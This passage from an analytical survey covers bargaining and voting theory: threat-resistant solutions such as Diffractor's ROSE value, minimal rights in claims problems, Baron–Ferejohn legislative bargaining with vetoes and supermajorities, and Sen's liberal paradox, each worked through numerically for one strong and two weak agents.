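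The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not always better for the weak either. Suppose, in the three-agent case without threats, that neither weak agent can use more than 30. The Nash solution gives each of them the full 30 and S gets 40. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, gains are proportional to the most each agent could gain, which is 20 for S and 5 for each weak agent. The gains therefore go in the ratio 4:1:1 and the payoffs are 43.3, 28.3 and 28.3, so the weak agents get less because they had little to gain. The egalitarian solution gives everyone a gain of 5, which leaves 5 unused unless a further rule assigns it to S.

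### Threats and attempts to resist them

In his 1953 theory, Nash worked out which threats the parties would choose. Take S and a single weak agent W, who would have 30 and 25 alone and can share 65 together. If they split the surplus over the disagreement point equally, S gets

x_S = d_S + (65 − d_S − d_W)/2 = (65 + d_S − d_W)/2

S therefore chooses the threat that maximizes d_S − d_W, and W chooses the one that minimizes it. If S can ruin W while losing 10 itself, the difference rises from 5 to 20 and S's payoff rises from 35 to 42.5. A threat raises S's payoff whenever it would hurt W more than S.

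Other theorists reached the same answer with different arguments. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that all the major solutions with threats coincide for two fully informed parties who can pay each other. Abreu and Pearce support Nash's threat solution for repeated games with contracts, including games whose circumstances change over time, so long relationships don't necessarily protect the weaker side.

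With three or more agents, S can also recruit allies. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) defines a value for any number of agents that accounts for their threats against each other. When everyone is fully informed, one can compute it by dividing the agents into two camps in every possible way. Each camp's score is its total payoff minus the other camp's, after both have chosen their best threats. An agent's value is the average score of the camps it belongs to, with each size of camp counting equally.

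In the example, suppose S can ruin both weak agents at no loss to itself and the joint project needs all three. S scores 30 alone, 55 with one weak agent and 100 with both, so its value is the average, 61.7. A weak agent scores −55 alone, 100 with both others, and an average of 12.5 with one other (55 with S, −30 with the other weak agent). Its value is therefore 19.2, which is lower than the 23.3 it gets under the simple Nash product because S can now join either weak agent in threatening the other. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* also has every group choose a joint threat. It then uses two axioms to derive a division closely related to the Shapley value, which works like the Shapley–Shubik index but with payoffs instead of votes.

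Rules like these reward anyone who invents new ways to hurt people. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, gives a simple example. If you acquire an option that you don't care about and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 from me for not using it. You never have to use the option, so you give up only what it took to invent it.

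Diffractor's first remedy is to count only fallback plans that each side would want to carry out given the other's plan. If ruining the weak agents would leave S even slightly worse off, S would not do it after the talks had failed, so the disagreement point goes back to the baseline. But the weak agents still need a floor, because the remedy does not help if S profits from the harm. If S can seize 10 from each weak agent and keep it, seizure is its best plan. The disagreement point is then 50, 15 and 15, and the agreement is 56.7, 21.7 and 21.7.

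Diffractor also acknowledges that this remedy can leave many acceptable pairs of fallback plans, with no obvious way to choose between them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two agents. A commenter points out that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. An S that came to enjoy ruining others could use ruin as a fallback again.

In September 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. The forum LessWrong lists it under *values handshakes*, where agents combine their goals instead of fighting. With two agents, one moves first and pays the other just enough to choose the action with the largest total payoff instead of its own favourite. The first mover picks its own action to keep as much as possible after that payment. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each agent goes first.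 In the example of S and W without threats, S gets 40 when it moves first, because W must have 25, and 30 when W moves first. S's average is 35, the same as under Nash.

Suppose S has a button that destroys 25 of W's payoff *whatever W does*. If S presses it, W will settle for 25 less, but there is also 25 less to share, so S gains nothing. But in the report's example, S ruins a weak agent only if that agent refuses the deal. Diffractor concedes that conditional threats like this still benefit the threatener. The benefit depends on what the threatener can get out of the deal, and beyond a certain point, threatening the victim with more harm doesn't increase it.

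The next table compares the two rules when S loses nothing by carrying out its threat and can propose to keep the whole 65.

| Harm to W if it refuses | Nash's solution (S, W) | ROSE value (S, W) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35, 30 | 35, 30 |
| 10 | 40, 25 | 40, 25 |
| 25 (ruin) | 47.5, 17.5 | 47.5, 17.5 |
| 60 | 65, 0 | 47.5, 17.5 |

When S moves first, it can get all 65 by threatening ruin, and a crueller threat would not get it more. When W moves first, S gets only its 30. The ROSE value therefore removes the reward for inventing threats worse than ruin, but S can still gain by threatening ruin.

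The final version of Diffractor's rule guarantees each agent at least what it can secure no matter what the others do. An earlier version for many agents did not. In Diffractor's counterexample, one of the "residents" of a shared house is a bomb that prefers exploding to not exploding by the equivalent of a dollar. The earlier version gave the bomb almost a dollar less than it would get by exploding, so it would explode. Even the final version's guarantee doesn't protect a weak agent that S can ruin, because that agent can secure only 0.

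S would also have to accept the rule. A threat-resistant solution is a proposal for how agents ought to bargain, and an agent capable of severe threats has reason to reject it because that agent gets more under Nash's solution. Somebody would have to build the rule into the agents or impose it on them. Anyone who could do that might also be able to stop S from carrying out its threats, which would help the weak agents more.

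### Minimal rights in claims problems

The term "minimal rights" sounds like another name for a floor that protects the weak. It comes from the theory of claims problems, whose modern study began with a 1982 article by Barry O'Neill. In a claims problem, several people have claims on something that is too small to satisfy all of them, such as the assets of a bankrupt firm. If E is the amount available, a claimant's minimal right is whatever would be left after everyone else had received their full claims:

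m_i = max(0, E − the sum of the others' claims)

Suppose there is 100 to divide and the claims are 80, 30 and 20. A claimant's minimal right is whatever is left after the other claims are met in full, or 0 if nothing is left. The other claims total 50 for the largest claimant, 100 for the middle one and 110 for the smallest, so their minimal rights are 50, 0 and 0. Subtracting the total shortfall of 30 from each claim, and counting negative results as 0, gives the same numbers. Only a claim larger than the shortfall has a minimal right above 0, which is why the largest claimant gets all the protection.

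The choice of rule can greatly affect how much the small claimants receive. If we pay everyone at the same rate until each has received their full claim or the money runs out, the awards are 50, 30 and 20, and both small claimants receive their full claims. If we pay the minimal rights first and then divide the remaining 50 equally, the awards are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7.

Minimal rights can still be defended. A claimant's minimal right is what would remain of the estate if all the other claims were paid in full, so nobody disputes it. The largest claimant also isn't necessarily powerful, and could be a pension fund with a large claim on a bankrupt company but no influence over the proceedings. But the formula doesn't account for threats, alternatives or skill, so it cannot identify a weak bargainer.

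### Floors that are too high or hard to measure

Floors can add up to more than the total available. If each weak agent had a floor of 40 and S had one of 30, the floors would total 110, and no agreement would be allowed. The simplest solution is to set each agent's floor at what it would have on its own. These floors add up to 80 in the example, and the agents can always reach them by leaving each other alone.

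That reply is not enough if the project goes badly after the agents can no longer withdraw. Suppose it yields only 70. The floors of 30, 25 and 25 then become claims on 70, with a shortfall of 10. The minimal rights are 20, 15 and 15, so they protect everyone in this case. Minimal rights also never add up to more than the amount available. If the agents share the remaining 20 equally, they end with 26.7, 21.7 and 21.7, and each bears a third of the shortfall. A contract could state such a rule in advance, since the agents are unlikely to agree on one after a shortfall.

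A floor can also make the strong party, S, leave. With two weak agents to pay, any floor above 35 leaves S with less than the 30 it has alone. If S could earn 45 elsewhere, it would leave at any floor above 27.5. A regulator may not know which case holds. If the two are equally likely and the weak agents get nothing when S leaves, a floor of 35 gives each of them 17.5 on average, while a floor of 27.5 gives each 27.5 for certain. A floor set at the weak agents' baseline leaves S at least its own baseline whenever the project creates any gain, but S may still leave if it could do better by taking what the weak agents have. In the seizure example, S has 50 without an agreement, and a floor of 25 leaves it exactly 50 with an agreement. Protecting the weak agents against seizure would remove S's reason to walk away.

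Researchers also disagree about how to measure what the parties get. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, challenges the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions by considering an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Both solutions call for a coin toss, but an arbitrator who follows the standard axioms for decisions under risk cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. Peitler's alternative puts each party's payoffs on a scale from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best possible outcome, and maximizes the sum. He argues that fairness means giving each party equal consideration, which does not require equal expected results. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 percent of cases.

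Peitler's rule offers the weak agents little protection. When S and the poor agent W divide 100, it gives W only 25, less than either of the solutions he criticizes does. In the three-agent example without threats, every way of dividing the gain has the same sum, so under the rule giving all of it to S is as good as any other division. If S can ruin the others and there is a ban at 25, the rule gives S 50 and the others 25 each. The ban reduces the most S can gain to 20, so each unit S gets counts for more on the common scale, and S receives everything above the floors. Peitler also characterizes a version that weights the parties differently, and the weights can represent bargaining power.

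A floor at the baseline avoids much of this dispute because it only requires comparing two situations for the same agent. W1 must be at least as well off under the agreement as it would have been alone, and that comparison gives the same result whether its payoffs run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. An equal floor for every agent, however, requires a common scale. If the parties cannot agree on the baseline, a regulator could instead guarantee specific things, such as a number of hours on a computer or the safety of W1's data. These are easier to check but may not be what W1 most needs.

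## Voting theory on vetoes and higher thresholds

A guaranteed minimum settles only part of a bargain. If a vote can bind the losers, the voting rule determines much of the rest. The standard model, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, describes how legislators divide a budget.

### Dividing 100 by vote

In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a division of the money, and all the agents vote on it. If enough of them approve, the game ends. Otherwise, another round begins with a new draw, and the money is worth less because of the delay. A discount factor δ measures the loss. With δ = 0.9, 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. The agents receive nothing until they agree, so the model does not yet use the payoffs of 30, 25 and 25 that S, W1 and W2 would get alone. Theorists usually assume that each agent behaves the same way in every round, whatever happened before.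 Squintani explains in *Models of Elections* that the model then has a single symmetric solution, in which the first proposal passes.

With equal chances of proposing, each agent expects 33.3 at the start of a round. An agent that votes no therefore expects 33.3 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 33.3 = 30 today, so it accepts any offer of at least 30. Under majority rule the proposer needs one partner, so it offers 30 to one agent and nothing to the other, and the division is 70, 30 and 0. Under unanimity it must offer 30 to both, and the division is 40, 30 and 30. Each agent expects 33.3 under either rule, but unanimity removes the one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

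These results assume that nobody can amend a proposal. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that allowing amendments reduces the proposer's advantage. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, reanalysed the version with amendments and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. Amendments may therefore protect weaker agents less than the original analysis suggested.

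### A veto for one weak agent

Now give W1 a veto under majority rule, so that a proposal needs W1's vote and one other. Set the total at 1, and let v be the share W1 expects and u the share each of the other two expects. When W1 proposes, it pays one partner δu and keeps the rest. When S or W2 proposes, the proposer pays W1 δv and gives the third agent nothing. W1 proposes a third of the time, so

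v = (1/3)(1 − δu) + (2/3)δv

The shares add up to 1, so u = (1 − v)/2. Substituting this gives

v = (1/3)(1 − δ/2) / (1 − 5δ/6)

With δ = 0.9, W1's expected share is 73.3 of the 100, and the expected shares of S and W2 each fall from 33.3 to 13.3. If W1 proposes, it keeps 88 and gives away 12. If S proposes, it has to give W1 66 and keeps 34, and W2 gets nothing.

The veto meant to protect W1 cut the expected share of W2, the other weak agent, by more than half. W2 is no longer valuable to S as a partner, because S can't pass anything with W2's vote alone. S and W2 also compete to be the one partner W1 needs, so each will accept a smaller share. A designer who gives vetoes to only some weak agents should expect the others to lose part of their share.

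The more patient the agents are, the worse this gets.

| Discount factor | Agent with the veto | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| 0.9 | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 96.2 | 1.9 |

The Shapley–Shubik index gives a sole veto holder two thirds of the power in all three rows because it does not depend on patience. In *Voting and vetoing* (1996), Winter proves that members without a veto earn zero in every equilibrium of his bargaining game. Nunnari (2021) notes in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* that these members' share declines to zero as the cost of delay becomes negligible.

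Winter studies two ways to reduce this excess power, a deadline and a larger committee. Both lower W1's share in the three-agent example. If the talks end after one proposal, the veto gives W1 no advantage, because any agent would get zero by refusing. W1's expected share is then 33.3, compared with 43.3 if there are two rounds and 50.8 if there are three. Adding two more agents without a veto, and requiring three votes out of five, lowers W1's share from 73.3 to 57.9. But four agents now split the remaining 42.1, so W2 and the other agents without a veto get 10.5 each, which is less than W2 got before.

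A veto holder might also get more for its consent by announcing in advance that it will reject anything below a certain amount, a form of holdout. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives every round an extra stage in which players can make such announcements.

### The right to propose

So far every agent has had the same chance of making a proposal. Suppose instead that W1 has a veto but can never propose. The other agents then have to offer it only δv, so v = δv, and v must be zero. W1 can refuse any offer, but the next one will also be zero. If each agent keeps what it would have alone until they all agree, W1 gets exactly its 25, because the veto protects what it already has but wins it no share of the gain from agreement.

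If W1 proposes with probability p, and S and W2 split the remaining chances equally, the formula becomes

v = p(1 − δ/2) / (1 − δ + pδ/2)

With δ = 0.9 and p = 1/12, W1 expects 33.3, the same as under majority rule with equal chances and no veto, but it gets at least 30 every time. S and W2 also expect 33.3 each, but each gets nothing half the time instead of a third of the time. So a designer can guarantee one weak agent a minimum without raising its expected share, by giving it a veto and taking away most of its chances to propose, but this adds risk for the agents without a veto.

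*Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining* (McCarty, 2000) aims to clarify the separate roles of proposal rights and veto rights. According to the summary on adambrown.info, the designers of a constitution could produce almost any expected outcome by adjusting either or both. A bargaining rule that specifies only who may block a proposal therefore leaves much of the outcome open.

A strong agent is likely to make more of the proposals because it has the staff, information or computing power to draft them. The table compares the case where all three agents are equally likely to propose with one where S proposes 60 percent of the time and each weak agent 20 percent. The figures are expected shares for S, W1 and W2, with δ = 0.9.

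| Voting rule | Equal chances to propose | S proposes three times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 45.2, 27.4, 27.4 |
| Unanimity | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 60, 20, 20 |
| Majority, with a veto for W1 | 13.3, 73.3, 13.3 | 24.9, 64.9, 10.1 |

Giving every agent a veto leaves the weak agents worse off here than simple majority rule does. Under unanimity, each agent's expected share equals its chance of proposing, however patient the agents are. Under majority rule, W1 and W2 exclude S whenever they propose and choose each other as partners, because S expects to do well in the next round and so would demand a larger share for its vote. Under unanimity they can't exclude S, so they must give it a large enough share to win its vote.

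The order of proposals matters too. In *Multilateral Bargaining for Resource Division*, Fatima and Wooldridge study software agents that take turns proposing in a fixed order, have weighted votes and get nothing if they miss a deadline. An agent's share depends only on its place in the order and whether it has a veto, not on its weight. An agent without a veto gets nothing unless it moves first. In one example, the agents have 2, 1 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs four. The two agents with two votes each have a veto and split the resource almost equally, while the agent with one vote gets nothing.

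If nobody has a veto and S, W1 and W2 propose in that order, S takes everything. W2 knows that W1 could pass a proposal without W2's vote in the next round, so W2 will vote for S's proposal even if it gets nothing. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the random draw gives each agent a chance of proposing next, which makes its vote worth 30.

An agent that controls the whole agenda can do better still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each of which becomes the default for the next vote if it passes. In a class of problems that includes dividing money, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to later proposals.

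A veto is worth more if the proposer doesn't know what the vetoer wants. Suppose two agents must choose how much data to share, on a scale from 0, the status quo, to 1, which the proposer likes best. If the proposer knows that the vetoer's ideal point is 0.3, it can offer 0.6, which the vetoer will accept because it is no further from 0.3 than the status quo is. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) shows that a proposer who doesn't know the vetoer's ideal point may do best to let the vetoer choose anything between 0 and 1, in which case the vetoer picks 0.3. This is the proposer's best plan if, for example, high ideal points are less likely than low ones. The result is less useful when the agents are dividing money, because everyone knows that each of them wants more.

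### When agreements can be reopened

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the game ends with the first agreement. But many real agreements stay in force only until somebody proposes a change, so a weak agent has to consider what its vote will lead to later.

Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, give an example with five players and ten indivisible units of wealth. Players 1 to 4 have 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Player 5 has none, but it makes all the proposals and holds the only veto. A change needs three votes. If there were only one round of voting, player 5 would take everything from players 3 and 4 with the support of players 1 and 2, who would lose nothing. Players 3 and 4 would then have nothing to lose, so in a later round player 5 could use their votes to take everything from players 1 and 2. Players 1 and 2 foresee this and refuse to support the first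 proposal. A division is stable in this example only if three of the players without a veto hold equal amounts and the fourth has nothing, as in 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 for player 5.

Formal protection can destroy this informal kind. Suppose player 1 also gets a veto. It no longer needs players 2 and 3, so they lose an ally. One possible result is that player 1 rises from 3 units to 4 and player 5 from 1 to 3, while players 2 and 3 each fall from 3 to 1. Player 4, who had nothing, gets 1 for its support.

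Raising the threshold from three votes to four can have a similar effect. With n players and k votes needed for a change, it takes n − k + 1 players to block one. With five players, the higher threshold reduces the number needed to block a change from three to two. Players 1 and 2 can then protect each other and let player 5 take player 3's wealth, so holdings of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 1 can become 3, 3, 0, 0 and 4. Diermeier and colleagues find that adding a veto player or raising the threshold almost always leads to some redistribution.

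The three-agent case is starker. If only S has a veto and a change needs two votes, holdings of 50 for S and 25 each for W1 and W2 are stable, because W1 knows that if it helped S take W2's 25, its own 25 would be next. If W1 also has a veto, its holding is safe whatever happens to W2, so S and W1 can take W2's 25 and share it.

Diermeier and colleagues assume patient players, indivisible units and behaviour that does not depend on the order of proposals. Nunnari studies three players who can divide a sum as finely as they like, and finds that weak players cannot always rely on each other for protection. Whatever the starting point, there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player gets arbitrarily close to taking everything. It does so gradually, at each step taking from one of the other two players and paying the other a premium for its cooperation, since that partner knows that a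 richer veto player will be harder to bargain with later. If the players are impatient enough, the only stable outcome is that the veto player takes everything. Nunnari's laboratory experiments support the main predictions.

He also tests in theory whether letting the veto player make fewer proposals would help. It slows the process, but the others still lose everything in the long run unless the veto player cannot make any proposals.

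*Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (2025), by Sethi and Verriest, uses much the same set-up but rules out equilibria that a group of players could profitably abandon together. The two players without a veto then do protect each other if they are patient and start with large enough shares. According to the abstract of an earlier version, their cooperation is more likely if the initial division is more equal. The abstract also says that a veto player that rarely proposes can eventually take everything by bribing the other two in turn, whereas one that proposes often may drive them to form a lasting bloc. A strong agent could therefore end up with more by giving away some of its proposal rights, while appearing generous.

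These models differ on when weak agents will defend one another, but in all of them a weak agent does so only because it expects to suffer later itself. Protection that leaves W1 secure and W2 exposed therefore removes W1's reason to defend W2.

### The dispute over supermajorities

The classic case for higher thresholds comes from public finance. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and that approval require a near-unanimous vote. Suppose a project costs 30, split equally, and is worth 14 to S, 11 to W1 and nothing to W2. S gains 4 and W1 gains 1, so a majority approves it, even though W2 loses 10 and the group loses 5 overall. Under unanimity the project fails however the cost is split. If it were worth 40 in total, some division of the cost would leave everyone better off, and under unanimity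 the agents would have a reason to find it.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a rule requires more votes, each person faces less risk of harm from decisions they oppose, but reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining. The best threshold minimizes the total of this expected harm and effort, so it should be higher for decisions that can do more damage, such as changes to property rights. This is also the best theoretical argument for asymmetric thresholds. If terms that favour S are the most likely to ruin somebody, they should need more consent.

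The political scientist Douglas Rae pointed out in 1969 that people can also lose when a change they want fails. Suppose each of the three agents is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Under majority rule, an agent gets an unwanted change one time in eight and misses a wanted one equally often. Under unanimity, it never gets an unwanted change, but it misses a wanted one three times in eight. An agent should therefore prefer unanimity only if an unwanted change hurts it more than twice as much as a missed one. That condition easily holds for an agent that could lose its whole livelihood in a vote, but not for one that has little now and hopes to improve on it.

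McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority more than any other system because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose the current division gives 80 to S and 10 to each weak agent. Under majority rule, W1 and W2 can replace it. Under unanimity, S can block any change, so the higher threshold protects whoever gains from the status quo. Majority rule also lets an agent with nothing offer another agent a better deal. If S has 70, W1 has 30 and W2 has 0, W2 can propose an equal split with W1, who gains 20 by accepting.

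This defence works only if agreements can be reopened. It fails in Baron and Ferejohn's original model, where the first vote is final, and it does little to protect an agent that cannot survive a round with nothing. McGann's argument also assumes that new majorities can form. If S makes nearly all the proposals, W2 may never get the chance to offer W1 an equal split.

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that only majority rule meets four conditions on group decisions. Two of these are anonymity, which requires equal treatment of voters, and neutrality, which requires equal treatment of outcomes. An ordinary supermajority rule is anonymous but not neutral, since it favours the status quo. An asymmetric threshold for terms that favour S breaks both conditions, because it depends on who would benefit. Its defenders need to explain why S deserves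 different treatment, which again depends on measuring power.

Rules that restrain majorities don't necessarily protect the weak. The *Journal of Democracy* article *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes rules protecting the rights of individuals or ethnic minorities from those protecting the interests of minorities with considerable power. A plain two-thirds or unanimity rule, like the proportional veto, does not distinguish between a powerful minority such as S and a vulnerable one.

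### The asymmetric threshold step by step

Under the rule discussed earlier, any two agents may approve a division giving S at most 36.7, but a larger share for S needs all three votes. In Baron and Ferejohn's model with equal chances to propose, S would now have to offer each weak agent 30 and keep 40 whenever it wanted more than 36.7. A weak proposer still needs only one partner. If weak proposers always chose each other, S would expect less than they do and would accept a smaller share, so they would turn to S instead. In equilibrium they always choose S. S therefore gets 40 when it proposes and 30 when it doesn't, and it never ends up with nothing. Each weak agent gets 70, 30 or 0 with equal probability, just as it would under plain majority rule, so the rule doesn't help the agents it was meant to protect.

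The asymmetric rule works much better if S's strength lies in making proposals. When S proposes 60 percent of the time, the rule lowers its expected share from 45.2 under majority rule to 33.3 and raises each weak agent's from 27.4 to 33.3. Requiring unanimity for every proposal would give S 60. The asymmetric rule avoids this because S needs everyone's consent to use its advantage, but the weak agents can still pass a proposal without S.

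A rule that protects weak agents only against terms favouring S needs a way to decide which terms those are. This is easy when the agents are dividing a single sum of money, but harder for a contract, which may cover data, computing time, liability and control over later decisions. If the agents decide by majority, S and W1 can declare that a term doesn't favour S, and W2 loses its protection before the vote on the term itself. If the weak agents decide, they can label every term they dislike as favouring S. An outside judge avoids both problems but needs to know what the terms are worth to each agent, and the agents have reason to mislead the judge. Whether a term favours S also depends on the comparison used. A change that moves S from 20 to 30 favours S compared with the status quo, but not compared with the 30 it would have alone.

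**Bundling and splitting.** Suppose a proposal needs all three votes if S's share exceeds 36.7 percent, and S claims that two projects are worth 100 each. The first gives S 60 and each weak agent 20, so it needs all three votes. The second gives S 10, W1 80 and W2 10. If S bundles them, its share is 70 out of 200, or 35 percent, so S and W1 can pass terms that W2 could have blocked. If the second project turns out to be worth only half what S claimed, S has actually received 65 out of 150, or 43 percent.

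Testing every proposal separately creates the opposite problem. If only gains of more than 5 for S need full consent, S can avoid that requirement by asking for 4 three times, for a total of 12. Counting S's gains cumulatively would stop this, but clause-by-clause voting also breaks up fair exchanges. S may offer the others computing time in return for a larger share of the revenue. The weak agents could accept the computing time with two votes while W2 blocks the larger revenue share, so S would have no reason to make the offer.

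**Buying one weak vote.** Even without bundling, the rule lets S and W1 vote themselves 36.7 and 63.3 and leave W2 with nothing. If W1 then pays 20 to S under a private side contract, S ends with 56.7 and W1 with 43.3. Both do better than in the equal split of the gain, where S had 36.7 and W1 had 31.7, and the extra comes entirely from W2's share. The threshold has not stopped S from taking more than 36.7. To prevent this, somebody has to find the side contract and count it as part of the deal.

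With more weak agents, S can also make them compete. Suppose S makes all the proposals, each weak agent earns b per round until there is an agreement, and an agreement is final. S needs the votes of a fraction k of the weak agents, picks them at random and leaves the others with nothing. An agent that refuses keeps b for one more round, but S may leave it out next time. The lowest offer it will accept, per round, is

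r = b(1 − δ) / (1 − δk)

With two weak agents, b = 25, δ = 0.9 and plain majority rule, S needs one weak agent's vote, so k is 1/2 and S can offer that agent only 4.5 and keep 95.5. If there are ten weak agents and S needs eight of them, it still has to offer each of the eight only 36 percent of b, which is what the agent earns alone. The offer rises to 53 percent if S needs nine, and reaches the full b only if S needs all ten. As the agents become more patient, the required offer falls towards zero for every threshold short of unanimity. A rule that requires nearly everyone's consent may therefore protect weak agents much less than it appears to, unless agreements can be reopened or the weak agents can commit to refusing together.

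A poor agent also sells its vote for less, since the price in the formula is proportional to b. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) find something similar in their model of constitutions, where checks on a president reduce what politicians can take for themselves and so make them cheaper to bribe. Voters in countries with weak institutions may therefore prefer to do without the checks.

S can also win unanimous consent while offering little if it controls later proposals. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, model an agenda setter who serves for two periods. Legislators vote for the first proposal to keep their chance of belonging to the winning coalition in the second period, and they may unanimously approve policies that benefit few or none of them. For example, suppose S will later need only one of two weak agents, and will give that one 25 and the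 other nothing. A weak agent that supports S today keeps a half chance of getting the 25, worth 12.5, while one that refuses is certain to be excluded. Both would therefore accept up to 12.5 less than they have now, and S would get all three votes. Dahm and Glazer find that entitlements can reduce this power by limiting what the agenda setter can redistribute later.

**Cutting the strong agent's share.** The rule makes it harder to raise S's share than to lower it. If W1 and W2 agree to always choose each other, S gets 36.7 when it proposes and nothing otherwise, which averages 12.2 if all three are equally likely to propose. That is far below the 30 it has alone, so it would rather not take part. The pact is fragile because W1 could then get S's vote by offering it 11 instead of offering W2 39.5. But the weak agents may be able to keep the pact if they deal with each other often.

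A stricter version of the rule, under which *any* increase for S needs three votes and any cut needs two, works like a ratchet. S may accept a cut in a bad year and never recover the loss, since either weak agent can block the increase. If the weak agents know that S can get 30 alone, they could push it down to 30 and keep 35 each without driving it out. If they don't know S's limit, they may push too far. Suppose they think S has an 80 percent chance of getting 30 elsewhere and a 20 percent chance of getting 36. Leaving S with 36 gives them 32 each for certain. Pushing it down to 30 gives them 35 each if it stays and 25 if it leaves, an average of 33. They would therefore push S down to 30, with a 20 percent chance that the project collapses.

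The simplest fix is to require S's consent to any division that gives it less than it would have alone. S can then veto its own losses but not how the gain is divided. Applying the rule to the weak agents would give them the same protection. Shareholder votes and the Council of the European Union use more elaborate combinations of consent requirements. Like a floor set at the baseline, the simple version depends on an estimate of what each party would have alone, and W1 and W2 would want the estimate for S to be low.

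## Social choice theory on rights and guarantees

If a vote can leave an agent worse off than it would be alone only with that agent's consent, the agent has a right that no majority can remove. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, two such rights are enough to conflict with what everybody wants, even though each right covers only its holder's own affairs.

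### Sen's paradox

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that no rule for ranking options can meet three modest demands without sometimes producing a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The rule must work whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the preferred option higher (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each be decisive over some pair of options, meaning that the rule ranks that pair as that person does.

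In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude's discomfort delights him. Failing that, he would like to read it himself, and he likes it least if nobody reads it. Each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. There is then an objection to every outcome:

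- If nobody reads it, Lewd objects, because he would rather read it and that is his decision.
- If Prude reads it, Prude objects, because he would rather nobody did and that is his decision.
- If Lewd reads it, both object, because both would rather Prude read it.

The problem extends beyond this example. Suppose A is decisive between X and Y, and B between Z and W. From best to worst, A ranks the options W, X, Y, Z, and B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. A's right puts X above Y, and both people put Y above Z. B's right puts Z above W, and both people put W above X, which completes a cycle. If the two pairs share one option, the conflict arises as in the book example. If both people are decisive over the same pair, it arises whenever they disagree about that pair.

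### Replies to Sen

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls this a system of alienable rights. Prude can see that if he exercises his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude waives the right and reads it himself, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

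Sen objected that Gibbard's system always sacrifices the right and never the unanimous preference. He also pointed out that Lewd could hardly make sure Prude read the book once he had it. Lewd could also bluff. Suppose he most wants Prude to read the book, but would rather leave it on the shelf than read it himself. If he admits this, nobody reads it, but if he pretends that he is about to read it, Prude waives his right and Lewd gets his favourite outcome. A strong agent could likewise get a weak agent to waive a right by making a threat it would never carry out.

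Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* that Sen's solution relies on a person who wants his preferences to count only where they are compatible with other people's preferences about their own affairs. If Prude is such a person, his wish to keep the book from Lewd no longer counts, and Lewd reads it.

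Robert Nozick, also writing in 1974, argued that rights remove options rather than rank them. Once Prude has decided not to read and Lewd has decided to read, only one outcome is left, so society has nothing to rank. This gets rid of the circle, but unless the two men strike a deal, they still end up with an outcome they both like less than Prude reading the book.

Later theorists, among them Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, defined a right as a set of permitted moves in a game. Suppose there are two copies of the book, and each man may read or not as he pleases. Prude doesn't read, Lewd does, and both would have preferred the reverse. Gotoh and colleagues note that others have found several natural versions of the paradox in such games, so the new definition does not remove it. Sen replied that everything depends on how society decides which moves to permit. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate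 this with a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place that has no convention about smoking. One could claim a right to smoke and the other a right to clean air, and the definition doesn't settle which claim should win.

Permitted moves are still the most useful of these ideas for a weak agent, because they can cover what happens when talks fail. If S is not permitted to ruin W1 or W2, the weak agents get 31.7 each, instead of the 25 each they would get from a ban on low agreements. But S might claim that ruining W1 is within its own rights, for instance if it does so by cutting W1 off from a network that S owns. S and W1 are then in the same position as the smoker and the non-smoker.

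Some philosophers define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, even if the other never uses it. This republican account seems to suit W1 well, since S can profit from its threat without carrying it out. However, List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

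### May the holder trade the right away?

A guarantee that nobody can override may be one that no vote can remove, or one that even its holder cannot give up. The difference matters a good deal to a weak agent, because others can pressure it to sell any right it can sell.

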